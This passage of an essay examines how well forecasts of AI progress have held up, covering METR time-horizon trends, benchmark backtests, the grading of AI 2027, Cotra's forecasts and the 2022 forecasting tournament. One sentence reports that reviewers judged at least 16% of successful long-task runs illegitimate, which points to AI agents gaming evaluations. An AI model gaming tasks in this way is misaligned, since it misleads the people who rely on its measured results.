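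A single AI series allows few hindcasts for the same reason. With eight yearly values, from 2019 to 2026, and each forecast fitted to five yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond's procedure allows only three forecasts, two one year ahead and one two years ahead. They could draw firm conclusions only because they pooled data from many technologies.

Their sample makes extrapolation look somewhat better than it is. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole period, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster in the past would not have known which to drop. Even among the technologies they kept, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast when the forecast looked more than 11 years ahead. Measures of AI progress are selected in a similar way, since a chart of a measure that had stopped rising would attract little attention.

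Hindcasts can also show how much two methods' errors overlap. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time alone (Moore's law) with forecasts based on cumulative production (Wright's law). In the vast majority of cases, the two missed in the same direction and by a similar amount, so their agreement was weak evidence that either was right. A similar comparison of forecasts based on time horizons, benchmarks and revenue would be more informative than another forecast of the same year.

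### METR's trend after publication

The first version of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025, reported that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. According to a METR note from January 2026, time horizons rose about sixfold in the nine months after it was published. Doubling every seven months would have produced a 2.4-fold rise over that period. A sixfold rise requires doubling about every three and a half months.

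That comparison depends on a few noisy scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 289 minutes, 4.9 times as long. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 began at 109 minutes, so its score alone could not rule out the slower rate. According to the note, comparisons between models are a bit more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because the models' results are correlated.

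The miss is clearer over a longer period. By November 2026, the reported work-week horizon was about 41 times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the original trend would have given a factor of eight. METR had changed its tasks twice by then, but those changes would have to account for more than two doublings for the original rate to hold.

Some faster rates had already been published by April 2025. The table applies the original rate and three faster ones, without refitting, to two periods. The first runs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, and the second from Opus 4.5, at its revised 320 minutes, to METR's update of 20 November 2026.

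| Doubling time | Forecast for Nov 2025 | Miss, in doublings | Forecast for Nov 2026 | Miss, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 212 days (all models since 2019) | 2 h 24 min | 1.0 too low | 17 hours | 1.2 too low |
| 191 days (since 2023, longer tasks) | 2 h 39 min | 0.9 too low | 20 hours | 1.0 too low |
| 4.5 months (Lifland and Jurkovic) | 3 h 55 min | 0.3 too low | 33 hours | 0.3 too low |
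| 104 days (2024 models) | 6 h 4 min | 0.3 too high | 59 hours | 0.6 too high |
| **Reported** | **4 h 49 min** | | **about 40 hours** | |

The one-year window beat the six-year window both times, although Kwa and colleagues had good statistical reason to distrust it because it contained so few models. Lifland and Jurkovic's compromise between the long-run and recent rates did best overall. They chose it for *AI 2027* before any of these results came in, so it deserves more credit than a window picked afterwards. An analyst who refitted in January 2026, as a proper rolling test requires, would have used METR's new doubling time of 131 days and forecast 36 hours for November.

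Two periods are still very little evidence, and these two aren't independent because Opus 4.5's score ends the first and starts the second. If METR overestimated that score, growth looks too fast in the first period and too slow in the second.

In the January note, one of the paper's main authors defends the original forecast, saying that it did well on the numbers the author considers most important: the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the projected date of 2030 for a one-month horizon. That seems too generous about the doubling time, and the 2030 date is still untested. Growth did remain roughly exponential, but the paper's 95% interval for the doubling time, even in its later version, began at 166 days. Starting from a horizon of 59 minutes, that rate would have given about three hours by November 2025.

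### A backtest with hindsight in the data

In a similar test with a different window, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, fitted a trend to frontier models released in 2023 and 2024 and compared it with the eight frontier models that followed. All eight had longer horizons than the trend predicted, typically by a factor of 3.6.

The eight misses in the same direction are closer to one failed forecast than to eight, because a single slope that is too shallow puts every later model above the line. The fitting window began with GPT-4 and the slow year after it, which lowered the slope. A fit to the 2024 models alone would have done much better.

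Nobody could have made this exact forecast at the end of 2024. Malo and colleagues used scores from Time Horizon 1.1, which METR published in January 2026. They also split the data at February 2025 because coding agents arrived then, which they knew only in retrospect. A strict hindcast would use the scores as they stood on the forecast date. This is often impossible for AI because METR measured many older models only later.

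Their paper also contains a real forecast, which has already had a first test. In October 2026, using time-horizon data through April, they extended two trends. The trend starting in 2023 reached a horizon of one 40-hour work week around December 2026, and the one starting in 2019 reached it in November 2027. METR's November 2026 figure fell almost exactly on the faster trend and a year ahead of the slower one. The same trends reach a one-month horizon in September 2027 and November 2028, respectively.

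### Benchmark scores missed in the other direction

Earlier backtests used ordinary benchmarks. In 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI used the scores of smaller language models to predict those of models trained with ten times as much computing power. His predictions were off by an average of 18 percentage points on individual tasks, but by only 6 points for the average score across a large collection of difficult tasks, because errors on single tasks partly cancel out.

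In February 2025, Govind Pimpale and colleagues backtested six forecasting methods on 38 models, then used one of them to forecast that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. *AI 2027* had expected 85% by mid-2025, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* calls progress on this benchmark surprisingly slow.

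In 2025, extrapolations of a programming benchmark were too high, while METR's extrapolation of time horizons on software tasks was too low. This may be partly because scores on a fixed benchmark flatten as they approach 100%, especially if some problems are faulty, while a time horizon can keep growing as long as there are harder tasks. Whether forecasters look too optimistic or too cautious about AI that year therefore depends on the measure, and critics and enthusiasts can each pick the one that supports their view.

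### Cotra's forecast and its replacement

In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. About a month later, after Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, Cotra raised the figure to over 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, provided anyone could still measure horizons that long.

Opus 4.6 had not passed the original median, but it was ahead of schedule. To get from Opus 4.5's horizon to 24 hours by the end of the year, horizons would have to double about every 174 days. That pace implies a horizon of about six and a half hours for a model released in early February. Barry's alternative analyses put Opus 4.6 between 5 hours 20 minutes and 8 hours 20 minutes, so much of the surprise may have been measurement error. Cotra had other reasons too. AI agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people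 weeks or months, though the agents' instructions were unusually precise.

If the horizon is now about 40 hours, the original median was 0.7 doublings too low and the replacement is at least 1.3 doublings too high. A few weeks of the year remain, but at the reported pace the horizon would grow only to about 52 hours by the end of it. The original forecast has been closer so far, which scoring only a forecaster's latest view would miss.

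Revisions to the measurements also make forecasts harder to score. METR first put Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours and later at 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A forecast of 13 hours for February would have been too low by the first estimate and too high by the second. *METR Benchmarking* also reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

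### Grading AI 2027

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) is the forecasters' assessment of their own scenario. It calculates a pace for each measure, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. It puts overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace and rates most of the qualitative predictions as on track.

In the scenario, AI advances from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. Dividing the time between April 2025 and each end of that period by 0.65 moves the start to late 2027 and the end to mid-2029, which are the dates the forecasters give. When they also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

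The 65% depends on how they averaged the predictions, first within categories, such as computing power and revenue, and then across them. Without the categories, the individual predictions have a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. At 84%, the same stretching gives mid-2027 to mid-2028, up to a year earlier than at 65%. They preferred the category average because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they consider less informative about how capable AI is. That is reasonable, and they disclosed the alternative, but the grading still involved another choice that could affect the result. They could have avoided this by publishing the grading rule with the scenario.

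The grade also depends on the starting values. One measure was how much AI speeds up AI research. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, apparently by one of the forecasters, *AI 2027* assumed too high a value for early 2025 because METR had not yet published its trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. By late 2025, the estimated speed-up had only just reached the value assumed for the start of the year. Measured from that value, a year of real progress looks like almost none, so the grade may be too harsh.

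Nine months later, the verdict on this measure had reversed. After METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, Mowshowitz judged the acceleration to be several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The two verdicts don't contradict each other, because his covered one company and one measure while the February grade covered many. But a reader who saw only one of them would get a very different impression of how well the scenario was doing, depending on which one it was.

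### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tested human judgement rather than extrapolated trends. Over four months, 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records on shorter-term questions) and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

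For one question, superforecasters and AI specialists predicted when a single AI system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn an Atari game. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval of 2035 to 2120. The AI specialists' median was 2046.

On another tournament question, superforecasters and AI specialists both gave far too low a probability that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later reported that the superforecasters had put the probability at 2.3% and the AI specialists at 8.6%.

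During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the specialists' spread grew by 35%. Discussion brought the superforecasters closer together around a late date, but their later record on mathematics provides no evidence that it also made them more accurate. One mathematics contest is too little to judge forecasts about 2060, but it does show that convergence doesn't guarantee accuracy.

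Hadshar also put some of the superforecasters' estimates into Bio Anchors, Cotra's 2020 model of when developers could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. This lowered the model's probability of transformative AI by 2050 from 46%, with Cotra's own inputs, to about 20%, and gave a median around 2080. Hadshar did not change the model's estimate of the computing power required, so the whole difference came from the other inputs.

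Several of Bio Anchors' inputs can already be checked, though nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050. Scott Alexander checked them in a retrospective that a commenter quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy, but she ignored the increasing length of training runs. The large error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result. Bio Anchors assumed 30% a year, and the retrospective puts the actual rate at 200%.

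Over five years, growth of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while growth of 200% a year multiplies it by 243. This 65-fold difference is large enough to outweigh good forecasts of the other inputs. Cotra had said she was least sure of this input, and had taken the rate mainly from a study of AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks, and is slower on easy ones where researchers have already found most of the improvements.

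A better estimate of algorithmic progress might not have fixed the forecast. A median around 2050 may have sounded respectable in 2020, and Cotra might have offset a higher rate of algorithmic progress with changes elsewhere in the model. The model left room for this. In 2022 she moved the median to 2040 through several changes, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. However, hardly any other studies of algorithmic progress existed in 2020, so she had little to choose from. The retrospective can show that the input was wrong, but not whether she would have accepted the date that a better estimate implied.

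Checking a distant forecast's inputs separately is still the most practical way to test it. This could have exposed the error in Bio Anchors decades before 2050. It also works for newer models, whose assumptions about research speed-ups, investment and computing power can prove wrong long before the predicted arrival dates.

### From next year to the next decade

Accuracy over short forecasts doesn't establish accuracy over long ones. Someone who correctly forecast a 40-hour horizon for November 2026 has been right over about three doublings. Reaching a 125-year horizon would take more than 12 further doublings, during which chips could run short or AI could take over much of AI research. None of the hindcasts covers a period in which either happened.

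There is also reason to doubt that the short windows, which did best in 2025 and 2026, will keep doing best. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, noted that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up such a large share of developers' computing budgets that they could no longer raise that share quickly. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November still means tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then. If it comes in 2027, the short windows will overshoot, and the long window may again look like the better choice.

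Any such record looks better than it was because people repeat the forecast that came true and forget the others its author made. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* complains that papers routinely open by calling AI progress fast, but that few people seem to say how fast or whether anyone predicted it. The best defence against selective memory is a complete list of forecasts. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded all 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits.

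Even a complete list of predictions needs to account for how hard each one was. A forecaster can raise their hit rate by making safer predictions, and a yes-or-no prediction without a probability doesn't show whether the forecaster thought it 55% or 95% likely. For arrival dates, a useful list would record every forecast with its interval and the date it was made, alongside what a plain extrapolation of the long-run trend gave on the same day. Cotra's figure of 24 hours, for example, beat the long-run trend's figure of just under 20 by only about a third of a doubling.
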